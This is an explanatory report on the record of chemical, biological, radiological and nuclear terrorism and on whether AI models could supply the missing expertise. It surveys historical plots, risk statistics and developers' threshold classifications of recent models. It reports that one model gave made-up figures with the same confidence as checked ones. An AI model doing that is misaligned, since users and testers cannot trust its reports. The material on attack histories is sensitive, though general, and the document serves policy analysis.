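A decade before the Tokyo attack, a much less ambitious plot made hundreds of people ill. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had built a commune in rural Oregon and wanted to control the county government. The commune was rich enough to own several jets and keep a 60-man police force, according to History News Network's *Has Any American City Ever Faced Biological Warfare?*, but the poisoning used little of that wealth. About a dozen members took part, including the nurse at the commune's clinic, Food Safety News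 reports.

An Oregon commune planned to make residents too sick to vote in November 1984. The salad-bar poisonings that September and October were a "trial run", according to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*. Of the 751 people who fell ill, 45 went to hospital, according to Bend Bulletin's *Oregon suffered largest bioterrorist attack in U.S. history, 20 years ago* (2001). The commune then realized it could not win the election, withdrew its candidates and dropped the larger attack.

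The trial run achieved its aim, and the plotters got away with it for months. The county normally reported fewer than five such infections a year. Health officials considered a deliberate attack but thought it unlikely, and learned the truth only after the FBI investigated the commune for other crimes, according to CHDS's *Rajneeshee Bioterror Attack*. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) describes a careful investigation in which epidemiologists linked most cases to ten restaurants and identified eating from salad bars as the main risk, but found no shared supplier, water source or food that could explain the outbreak.

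The case is only a limited exception to the general record of failure, because the plotters wanted to make people ill for a few days, which is far easier than killing them. The public record of biological attacks may also be incomplete, since without the unrelated investigation this one might have remained an unexplained outbreak of food poisoning.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI and other agencies interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses on six continents. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, having concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

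No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could file charges. A scientific committee found the laboratory evidence consistent with the FBI's account but insufficient to prove where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt. The Justice Department replied that its case had always rested on the investigation as a whole, not on science alone. Most writers on terrorism accept the official finding, but the case is evidence about insiders only if that finding is correct.

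If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, he did more harm with a biological weapon than Aum Shinrikyo did, despite the group's wealth. His job gave him the organism, a laboratory and years of experience, and it made his purchases and working hours look normal.

The letters still killed only five people. Ackerman and Jacome note that the material was sophisticated but the delivery was crude, which kept the attack well below a catastrophic scale. By comparison, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. But the letters did cause nationwide alarm and influenced how President George W. Bush and his advisers saw the terrorist threat after September 11.

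### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda never carried out an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, although it had money, a refuge in Afghanistan until late 2001 and leaders who badly wanted such weapons. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen led the US government's effort to establish what the group had. His *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) describes two separate streams of work. The senior leadership kept control of the nuclear and anthrax projects, and Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, personally ran the anthrax work. Cells and trainers lower down experimented with crude poisons, mostly on their own initiative.

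As part of al-Qaeda's nuclear project, bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist before September 11. The scientist, who had lost his post because of his militant views, showed him a sketch of a bomb. Bin Laden claimed to have the material for one, but al-Qaeda had more likely bought radioactive waste. In November 2001 he told a journalist that the group already had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but nobody has found evidence that it did.

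Mowatt-Larssen gives several reasons why no attack happened. The American-led campaign after 2001 may have broken up the programmes, and the weapons are hard to make or steal. But he stresses that al-Qaeda's leaders would not settle for anything small. When a cell prepared a chemical attack on the New York subway in 2002 or 2003, Zawahiri cancelled it in favour of "something better". Mowatt-Larssen argues that al-Qaeda chose its weapons to suit its targets, and that few weapons of any kind would have been an adequate follow-up to September 11. He therefore rejects the usual assumption that terrorists are most likely to use whichever CBRN weapon is easiest to get.

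Robertson emphasises cost and politics instead. He cites a report that al-Qaeda abandoned its work on nerve gas as a waste of time and money, and argues that the leaders feared losing Muslim support and provoking an invasion of their new refuge in Pakistan. The explanations are compatible, but if the work became easier, a group held back by difficulty might try again, while one worried about its reputation might not.

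### Chlorine bombs in Iraq

Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, was more willing to use chemicals. In April 2004 Jordanian authorities stopped a plot by his network to attack government buildings and the US embassy in Amman with some twenty tons of chemicals and explosives. The authorities claimed the attack could have killed or seriously injured 80,000 people, a figure Hoffman repeats in The National Interest. But that estimate came from the government that had just foiled the plot, and an attack on that scale would have far exceeded anything the network ever achieved with chemicals.

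After Zarqawi's death in 2006, the group added chlorine to its vehicle bombs. It carried out about 20 such attacks on homes, markets and, once, American troops between October 2006 and June 2007, according to *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, 2018). One attack exposed as many as 300 civilians to the gas.

This campaign comes closer than any other case to a direct comparison, because the same group used the same kind of bomb with and without chlorine. Strack (2017), in *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*, reports that the chlorine made no difference to the number killed. A CIA officer who led operations against the bombers said that the explosions, not the gas, were killing people.

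The chlorine frightened people but caused no extra deaths, and it led American forces to pursue the bombers. Strack notes that the attacks stopped after a key leader was arrested. Binder and colleagues add that the Iraqi government seems to have suspended chlorine shipments, and that the group was losing ground to American reinforcements and Sunni tribes.

### Islamic State

Islamic State grew out of the same organisation but had resources its predecessors lacked. From 2014 it ruled and taxed a large population in Iraq and Syria and commanded some 30,000 fighters. It seized chemical plants and used the University of Mosul campus as a research centre, staffed by small teams of specialists, some from abroad, according to UN investigators quoted in Global Issues' *‘Turning point’ reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq* (2021). Some of its people had reportedly worked in Saddam Hussein's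 chemical weapons programme. Strack thinks their importance is sometimes exaggerated, since none was confirmed as a senior figure and there is no public evidence that the group ever made a nerve agent.

Islamic State did make sulfur mustard, a blister agent used in the First World War. Binder and colleagues believe Aum was the only non-state group that had previously produced a chemical warfare agent in useful quantities. According to Strack, Islamic State was also the first such group to combine a banned agent it had made itself with mortar bombs and rockets.

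Nobody knows exactly how often ISIL used chemical weapons. Binder and colleagues count about 37 attacks in Iraq and Syria, and Strack counts at least 76, from local news and social media reports that often lack independent confirmation. UN investigators later found evidence of a large attack on the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016 and at least 12 others, and had unconfirmed reports of 35 more, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*.

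The casualty figures are even further apart. Binder and colleagues found only a handful of confirmed deaths. For sulfur mustard, where laboratory tests make reports easier to check, they accepted one death, of a child, and 39 probable injuries. The UN team identified more than 3,000 victims. Its investigators had access to captured records and survivors' testimony, which researchers working from news reports lacked, and they may also have used a broader definition. A speaker at a UN event on Taza Khurmatu attributed cancers, miscarriages and chronic illness to the attack, which a count of battlefield casualties would leave out. The lower figure is probably too low, but the UN counted victims rather than deaths. By any estimate, Islamic State killed far fewer people with chemicals than with guns and bombs.

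Islamic State's chemical weapons programme declined even before the group lost its territory. In February 2016 American special forces captured one of the programme's leading figures, whose interrogation led directly to airstrikes on its people and buildings. Hiding the work took more effort, while its military value stayed small. By early 2017 the group had also found a substitute in cheap commercial drones, which it used to drop explosives behind enemy lines. The drones forced soldiers to take cover, much as gas had, and needed fewer specialists. Strack found no recorded chemical attack by the group between the fall of Mosul in mid-2017 and October 2017, although it was fighting for its survival.

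Islamic State also said little about these weapons. Its magazines and newsletters publicised even minor operations, yet Binder and colleagues found no mention of chemicals in issues published within about a week of 16 chemical incidents. The reason is unclear, but they suggest that the leaders may have found the results disappointing, feared that supporters would object, or regarded the programme as the pet project of a few members.

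### Radiological and nuclear attempts

Aum also wanted nuclear weapons. It bought land in Australia to look for uranium, and one of its leaders, Kiyohide Hayakawa, sought a nuclear weapon in the former Soviet Union and received offers starting at $15 million, according to Wikipedia. Aum never obtained one, and neither did al-Qaeda. Their efforts are the best-documented attempts by terrorists to acquire a nuclear weapon, and both stalled for lack of materials.

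Groups rarely use radiological weapons, even though the materials are within reach. Ackerman and Jacome report nearly 400 incidents between 1990 and 2010 in which dangerous radioactive material fell out of regulatory control, and say that the number has doubled since. Yet they found only one radiological attack or plot after 2012. In 1995 Chechen separatists left a container of radioactive material in a Moscow park, but they told journalists where to find it and never dispersed the contents. Ackerman and Jacome argue that radiological weapons are rarely used because they don't cause the immediate deaths and visible violence that most terrorists want, and may not be worth the risk or the likely retaliation.

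### Plots without AI

In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor linked to Islamic State's Afghan branch who was carrying raw material for ricin, a plant toxin. There were no reports that AI was involved. The plot resembled one by an al-Qaeda-linked militant in Britain in 2003 and another by an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018. None of the three plotters got as far as using a weapon. Because police intervened in the Gujarat case, it is unclear whether medical training would have helped. The case does show that educated extremists still choose such weapons without a chatbot's encouragement, so a plotter who used AI did not necessarily need it.

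### Money, skill and territory

A group's wealth did not reliably predict its results. Aum could afford almost anything on the open market, but its leaders lacked sound judgement and its biological team lacked relevant experience. The Rajneeshees, who were also rich, used a nurse and a clinic laboratory to cause far more illness than Aum's biological work did, because they were attempting something much easier.

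Degrees were also a poor guide to success unless they matched the task. Aum's chemists succeeded and its virologist failed, although their programmes had the same leader and funding and faced the same police. This is the best evidence from these cases that skill itself mattered. Ivins's career also suggests that it did, but as an insider he had materials and legitimate cover as well as skill, so his case cannot show how much an outsider would gain from skill alone.

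Territory gave Islamic State time, factories and freedom from the police, which Aum either lacked or could lose at any moment. These advantages allowed a few specialists to build a working chemical weapons programme. But holding territory also gave the group's enemies fixed targets to bomb, and it gave the group artillery, car bombs and drones, which were more useful than gas. Other organisations strong enough to make chemical weapons in quantity will often not need them, because they will have more useful weapons too.

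Lack of knowledge caused only some of these failures. Aum's biologists plainly lacked the knowledge they needed, and Islamic State's limited expertise probably kept it from making deadlier agents. But Aum's managers also misled their leader, and its members dismantled their laboratories because they feared a raid. Al-Qaeda's leaders cancelled an attack because they thought it was too small. The Iraqi bombers already knew how to build and deliver a bomb, and found that adding a chemical did not kill more people.

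## The case that the past record understates the danger

Some analysts accept most of this history but think it makes CBRN weapons look less dangerous than they are. Ackerman and Jacome call some of the hype about terrorists and these weapons overblown, yet they expect new technology and better-educated extremists to favour the attackers. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries most about terrorists releasing a disease that starts a pandemic, which none has managed to do. Neither argument depends on AI, and both start from the observation that a few decades of mostly small attacks are a poor guide to how bad the worst one could be.

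### Rare disasters and averages

Suppose 101 groups each attempt a CBRN attack, and 100 of them kill nobody while one kills 3,000 people. The average is about 30 deaths per attempt, and the total equals that of 1,500 conventional attacks with two deaths each. But an analyst who had seen only the first 50 attempts would have about an even chance of seeing only failures, and would then estimate the average at zero.

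Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to account for much of the total. If human height were distributed this way, with the same average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, according to *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007). The paper examined 10,878 terrorist attacks since 1968 that killed or injured someone, and found that the larger ones followed a power law, a heavy-tailed pattern in which each doubling in size cuts the frequency by the same factor.

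Clauset and colleagues' averages seem to reverse the sceptics' ranking, but chemical and biological weapons look worst only if the Tokyo subway attack is included. The 19 chemical and biological attacks killed or injured 274 people on average, compared with 19 for explosives and 4 for firearms. Tokyo accounts for 5,012 of the chemical and biological casualties, a figure Clauset and colleagues themselves call erroneously high. With a more cautious figure of 1,000 for Tokyo, the average is about 63. Without Tokyo, the other 18 attacks average about 11 casualties, fewer than explosives.

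September 11 killed nearly six times as many people as the next-largest attack, but its size should not have astonished analysts. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and fitted several heavy-tailed curves to the rest. The curves gave an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack that large over the period. However, the study gives little support to fears about CBRN weapons in particular. Chemical and biological attacks have an unusually heavy tail, but they are so rare that explosives contribute most to the estimated risk, followed by fire and firearms.

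Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, apply the same reasoning to biological attacks. On their curve, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Each tenfold step up the scale therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step below, and most expected deaths come from catastrophes that have never happened. The result depends heavily on where the curve stops. The average attack would kill about 60 people if no attack could kill more than 1,000, and about 2,000 if the limit were a million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend the curve to attacks that kill five billion, an extrapolation they themselves call naive.

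Their slope matches the one Clauset and colleagues found for 19 attacks, using figures that counted injuries as well as deaths and included the inflated Tokyo figure. The slope fits deaths alone less well. The Maryland database contains 65 attacks with known deaths from the agent, and the curve predicts that about two of them would have killed 1,000 people or more. None did, but even if the curve were right, that would happen by chance about one time in eight.

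### What a record without a mass-casualty attack rules out

The agents used in the 284 CBRN attacks and attempts in the Maryland database killed 546 people in total, so none of these cases caused 1,000 deaths that way. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials has a chance per trial below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. If the chance per trial is *p*, the chance that the event never happens in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, and is lower still for any higher *p*.

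What we can infer from the past record depends on which cases we count as trials. Ackerman and Jacome's 517 cases include groups that never got as far as an attack. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg 2009) counts only four significant attempts by non-state actors to develop or use biological agents: those of the Rajneeshees, Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the sender of the anthrax letters.

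| Record | Cases, none killing 1,000 people | Upper limit on the chance per case |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit or attempted use of any CBRN weapon (Ackerman and Jacome) | 517 | 0.6% |
| CBRN attacks and attempts (Binder) | 284 | 1.1% |
| Biological attacks and attempts (Binder) | 28 | 10% |
| Significant biological efforts (Leitenberg) | 4 | 53% |

The last row uses the exact formula, because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials.

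These limits rule out a one in ten chance that a typical CBRN attempt kills 1,000 people, but not a one in a hundred chance. For serious biological programmes, the history barely limits the chance. The rule also works for years instead of attempts. If the rate has been constant, 35 years without such an attack are compatible with a rate as high as one every 12 years. None of these figures is an estimate of the true chance, which could be far lower or even zero for the groups that have tried so far.

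The rule assumes that the trials are independent and alike, and that future ones will resemble them. Terrorist plots fit none of these assumptions well. According to *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a forecaster in 1864 who relied only on past data would have expected no US president to be killed in office over the next 40 years. Assassins killed three in that period. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem.

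Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that uncertainty should not reassure anyone. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, but allows a 10 percent possibility that it is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the analyst's favoured figure. Allowing for a chance lower than one in a million makes little difference, because one in a million is already close to zero. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 10 percent, which is usually a guess. An analyst who put it at 0.1 percent would get an overall chance of only about one in 500,000.

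### Diseases that keep spreading

The sceptics' arguments about wind, dose and quantity apply to weapons that harm only the people they reach directly, but a transmissible pathogen also spreads from person to person. If each infected person infects two others on average, a single case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and a million in the twentieth. The total harm then depends much less on the size of the first release and more on how far immunity, changes in behaviour and medical treatment limit the spread.

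An outbreak can also die out. If each person infects only 0.8 others on average, 100 initial cases lead to about 500 in total. A modest difference in how well the disease spreads therefore determines whether a transmissible weapon causes a limited outbreak or a growing epidemic.

Natural pandemics show how many people a large biological attack could kill. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, and smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many in the twentieth century. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt notes that even a comparatively mild pandemic virus can kill more people than any nuclear device. He told the US Congress in 2021 that, as far as anyone knew, no actor had a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands were likely to acquire one in the near future. He thought governments could still delay or prevent this (Esvelt 2021).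 His forecast assumes that researchers will identify and publish viruses that could cause new pandemics, and in 2022 he knew of no credible example.

An attacker cannot control whom a pandemic infects, so it would reach the attacker's own family, supporters and country. This makes it useless for most political purposes. Esvelt agrees that such weapons have no strategic value for states, because they spread slowly and kill indiscriminately. He thinks extremists might want them for blackmail but would struggle to prove that a new virus worked. That leaves zealots, his term for people who want mass death and whom no threat of punishment would deter. He estimates there are more than a thousand worldwide, though he rates their capacity for original research as nonexistent or variable.

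Such people do exist. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons in order to cause human extinction, and that a group called R.I.S.E. wanted to destroy most of humanity to protect nature. But they find that non-state actors have so far lacked the capability for a biological catastrophe. The danger comes from people who have both the wish and the skill to cause one. That combination may be rare, since years of disciplined scientific work probably put off many people drawn to apocalyptic violence. Aum's virologist, who had the wish and a relevant degree, still failed.

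Biology is another obstacle. Untreated, some diseases kill nearly everyone they infect, and others have reached almost every human community, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of none that combines the worst of every trait. Evolution may work against the combination, because a disease that kills quickly often has less chance to spread. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that biotechnology could remove this limit. Their claim can't be tested against the history of terrorism because it concerns future science.

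Esvelt does not think a catastrophe is inevitable "or even especially likely". He compares it to a large nuclear war, which governments work to prevent without waiting for evidence that it is probable. He disagrees with the sceptics mainly about how large a chance of millions of deaths a society should accept.

### Costs that death counts leave out

The anthrax letters killed five people, but spores contaminated 23 facilities and the clean-up took several years. *Effect of inoculation method on the determination of decontamination efficacy* puts the cost of decontamination alone at more than $290 million, and *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide* puts the cost of the whole clean-up at about $320 million. Health officials also advised roughly 10,000 people who might have inhaled spores to take antibiotics for two months.

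After the attack, the United States authorised spending to prevent and defend against biological weapons that reached $57 billion by 2009, Leitenberg reports. This is nearly 180 times the cost of the clean-up. The US Army's Strategic Studies Institute notes that the government committed almost $30 billion of it within four years, with virtually no analysis of the threat. An attacker who wanted to drain an enemy's budget could count that as a success. But while the attack made the clean-up necessary, Congress chose this further spending, and Leitenberg regards the choice as an overreaction.

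Chemical attacks can also burden hospitals with people who are frightened but unharmed. About 4,400 such people went to hospitals after the Tokyo subway attack, according to Ackerman and Jacome's figures.

The best evidence about radiological contamination comes from an accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987. Scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and people passed the glowing material inside it among friends and relatives. Four people died, and health workers who checked about 112,000 residents found some 250 contaminated. Crews demolished houses and removed thousands of cubic metres of waste. The case shows that a radioactive source can disrupt a city even when very few people die and nobody is trying to spread the material.

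American insurers already have to plan for something similar. Carpenter and colleagues describe a federal exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological bomb in a city centre, including property damage, business interruption and workers' medical claims. Companies must therefore put a price on an event that has never happened, though their estimates depend heavily on the scenario the government chooses.

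These costs weaken any ranking of weapons based on deaths alone. They do not necessarily put CBRN weapons ahead, because conventional attacks also cause expensive damage. Repairing the USS Cole cost more than three-quarters as much as cleaning up after the anthrax letters.

### Cheaper biology and failed predictions

Since the early 2000s, biosecurity analysts have argued that biology is becoming easier for small groups to misuse. Chyba and Greninger wrote that biotechnology would "almost inevitably" put more destructive power in the hands of small, technically competent groups. Hummel and Burpo argue in *Small Groups, Big Weapons* (2020) that weapons of mass destruction once required a state's money, facilities and experts, but that this is changing. Pavel and Venkatram, in *Facing the future of bioterrorism* (2021), cite iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer living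 cells, as evidence that amateurs can now do what only leading laboratories could do before.

According to Esvelt, other laboratories reproduce a typical technique within about a year of a leading laboratory developing it, and adapt it to new uses within three. Undergraduates can perform it after five years, and high school students after 12 or 13. Ackerman and Jacome add that free online courses now teach basic science to people in remote places, including extremists.

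The evidence on DNA prices is mixed. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) reports that the cost of made-to-order DNA fell for 20 years, then stalled from 2008 at around 30 US cents per base pair, the basic unit of DNA. The pause may have been temporary, since Esvelt in 2022 described the cost as still falling exponentially.

Jefferson and colleagues also draw the opposite conclusion from the student competition. The teams get a lot of help from senior scientists, their trained biologists do most of the laboratory work, and many experiments fail repeatedly. Amateur biologists told researchers that learning to use a pipette properly had taken weeks. Jefferson and colleagues point out that aircraft consist of standard, well-understood parts, but that this does not enable an ordinary person to build and fly one. Esvelt's timetable has a similar limit, because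 students usually learn a technique from a teacher in a working laboratory, and a clandestine group would have to manage without either.

If cheaper biology had already helped terrorists, their attacks should have become more ambitious. The Maryland researchers classed 70 percent of CBRN cases since 2011 as being of high concern, up from 47 percent before. But that figure covers all four kinds of weapon, over a period that includes Islamic State's chemical attacks. In biology, where the tools improved most, the recorded attacks since 2011 have used only toxins. The National Defense University's *WMD in the Digital Age* calls it naive to assume that states and terrorists will use these weapons as they did in the past, but says there are few direct links so far between new technologies and weapons of mass destruction. Trained people may benefit first. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's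 tectonic shifts and novel risks* expects the greater threat to come from insiders, unethical tinkerers and groups backed by states.

Similar warnings have a poor record. Leitenberg quotes a 1961 magazine article predicting that nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare would devastate the United States by 1980, "barring a miracle". In 2005 Senator William Frist called a biological terrorist attack within ten years inevitable. The US Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated its 2008 forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction, probably a biological one, somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, criticised the prediction when it first appeared, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2018 Ackerman and Jacome still knew of no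 unequivocal attack with such a weapon by a non-state actor. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes the official bioterrorism scenarios of the early 2000s as ranging from "very highly exaggerated to hysterical".

These failures count heavily against anyone who said an attack was inevitable, but much less against someone who puts the chance at 1 percent a year, because there would then be about a 70 percent chance of 35 years without an attack. Sceptics can fairly object that hardly any evidence could refute such a modest claim within a lifetime. Leitenberg worries that officials' repeated warnings about how useful biological weapons would be to terrorists may eventually persuade some to try them.

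## The case that AI supplies the missing expertise

Cheaper DNA and equipment are little use to a group if nobody in it knows how to work with them. Many people who worry about AI and CBRN weapons, especially biological ones, think an AI system could supply that knowledge.

### Two groups that have barely overlapped

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI policy, argues that some people could make a weapon that kills thousands and some would like to use one, but hardly anyone belongs to both groups. An AI system that gives anyone expert advice at any hour could give people who want to use such a weapon the skills to make one, which would raise the danger even if nobody new became violent.

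The argument depends on four claims:

1. Some people who want to use such a weapon fail, or never start, because they lack expertise.
2. AI models have enough of that expertise.
3. Someone without it can get it from a model and act on it.
4. Other obstacles, such as materials, money and the police, do not stop that person anyway.

The contrast between Aum Shinrikyo's chemists and its virologist gives the first claim some support. Sceptics mostly dispute the third and fourth claims.

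AI could quickly increase the small number of people who both can and want to make a weapon that could cause mass casualties. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people are able to make one and one in 100,000 of them wants to. The expected number who both can and want to is 0.1. If AI raises the number of able people to a million and the share who want to stays the same, the expected number rises to 10.

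That share might rise too. Years of supervised scientific training deter some violent people and give colleagues time to notice others, so an AI adviser that replaced some of those years would weaken this filter. But people who could not finish a degree may not finish a long clandestine project either, even with good advice.

### What an adviser adds to a search

A search engine finds pages written for a general reader. Someone whose bread will not rise can find a dozen possible causes online but still has to work out which one applies. An experienced baker would ask about the flour and the temperature of the kitchen, look at the loaf, and suggest one change. If that failed, the baker would use the result to choose the next one.

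AI models can now do much of this. They tailor answers to the user's situation, explain unfamiliar terms, and answer follow-up questions. They can also suggest why something went wrong, which matters because beginners with good instructions often cannot tell which step they got wrong. Some can interpret photographs. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 56 percent on a set of virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 22 percent.

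A group that gets advice from an AI does not have to win a human specialist over to its cause, or risk that the specialist might confide in friends. However, the company that runs the AI can refuse to help, keep a record of the conversation and close the account.

AI advice is not always good. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that it gave figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up. They could tell the difference only by working the figures out independently. Biologists found that its plans tended to be optimistic, though it revised them when challenged. A trained person can make these checks, but a beginner often cannot and so may follow bad advice.

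### How firmly people hold this view

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, takes one of the firmest positions, arguing that models already on the market have raised the danger of biological weapons. It says safety tests have underestimated that danger by assuming that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. As a counterexample, it cites the Norwegian terrorist who made explosives from written instructions for an attack in 2011. His case shows that a determined amateur can do difficult technical work alone, but it is weaker evidence about disease organisms, which, unlike explosives, have to be kept alive.

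RAND has no single position on the question. An earlier RAND study, which Carpenter and colleagues describe, found that access to a language model made little difference to teams planning a biological attack.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, is more cautious. It reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Those test results are consistent with the models giving novices a lot of help or none.

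AI companies spend money to guard against this possibility, but they do not predict disaster. Anthropic judged that, with its safeguards in place, the risk of catastrophe from Mythos 5 helping people make known weapons was low "but still not negligible".

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Karnofsky used the example of an AI-assisted biological weapon to argue for what he called if-then commitments. A developer would agree in advance how to respond if a model showed a certain dangerous ability, for instance by shutting it down. Many companies have since adopted similar policies, though these usually call for adding safeguards instead. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025.

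Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the known-weapon threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain an existing type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic's example of basic training is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, so a model can reach the threshold without being able to guide someone who has never studied the subject.

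A model reaches CB-2, the novel-weapon threshold, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The model would have to replace that specialist through the whole process, from design to use.

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels are roughly parallel. High covers meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical covers helping an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that could do the whole job without people. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the two levels. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

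### From precaution to the models of November 2026

Anthropic made the first of these precautionary decisions in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of security measures and limits on use. It did so because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its policy was meant to catch, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025).

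Two months later OpenAI did much the same, saying in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user, as High in biology and chemistry. According to wording archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, OpenAI called the decision precautionary and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

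| Date | Model | Developer's classification in biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, because tests could not rule out the risk |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | Treated as High |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1; not CB-2, but a "much less clear" judgment than before |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
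| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; not CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Conservatively treated as CB-1; not CB-2 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not CB-2 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Meet the High threshold |

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the known-weapon threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as doing so. A company that thought there was only a one in ten chance that its model had reached the threshold could still sensibly apply the safeguards, because omitting necessary safeguards might be far worse than applying unnecessary ones. Anthropic's classification is therefore a precaution, though commentators sometimes wrongly cite it as a finding that Claude lets a science graduate build a weapon.

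A company that adopts safeguards as a precaution also has less reason to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it may analyse this question in less detail once the necessary safeguards are in place. It said it would assume Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 unless it saw compelling evidence otherwise.

OpenAI's language has become firmer. In July 2026, it was still "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In November, it wrote that it had determined that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the threshold, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the models' system card. This is a stronger claim than treating models as High as a precaution, but it is still the company's judgment from tests, and no known attack has confirmed it.

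Verdicts on novel weapons have been harder to reach. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was too weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious errors to replace most kinds of world-class expert, though it thought replacement might already be possible in a few areas. It also expected the model to speed up well-funded expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chance of success. By September, Anthropic sounded more confident that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, was below the threshold for novel weapons. The model was modestly more capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic found that it still had poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch.

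OpenAI's testers found a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous new ideas from a version without safeguards and reported that it struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats, according to a passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

### Disputes over the verdicts

Companies reach these verdicts about their own products and have a commercial interest in the answer. Judging a model too dangerous could delay its release or restrict who may buy it. Some critics suspect the opposite bias, since companies also advertise how capable a model is when they warn about its dangerous abilities. Outsiders can see only the evidence that a company chooses to publish.

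Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 agreed with Anthropic that the model had probably not crossed the novel-weapon threshold, but they criticized how Anthropic reached that conclusion. It had relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three rated the model's help with chemistry; two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside testers access to assess other kinds of risk.

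Outsiders have some role in testing. Independent specialists graded one of the Mythos 5.1 exercises, and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte tested Mythos 5. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct step change in biology. This confirmation is useful, but the company still decides who gets access and makes the final classification.

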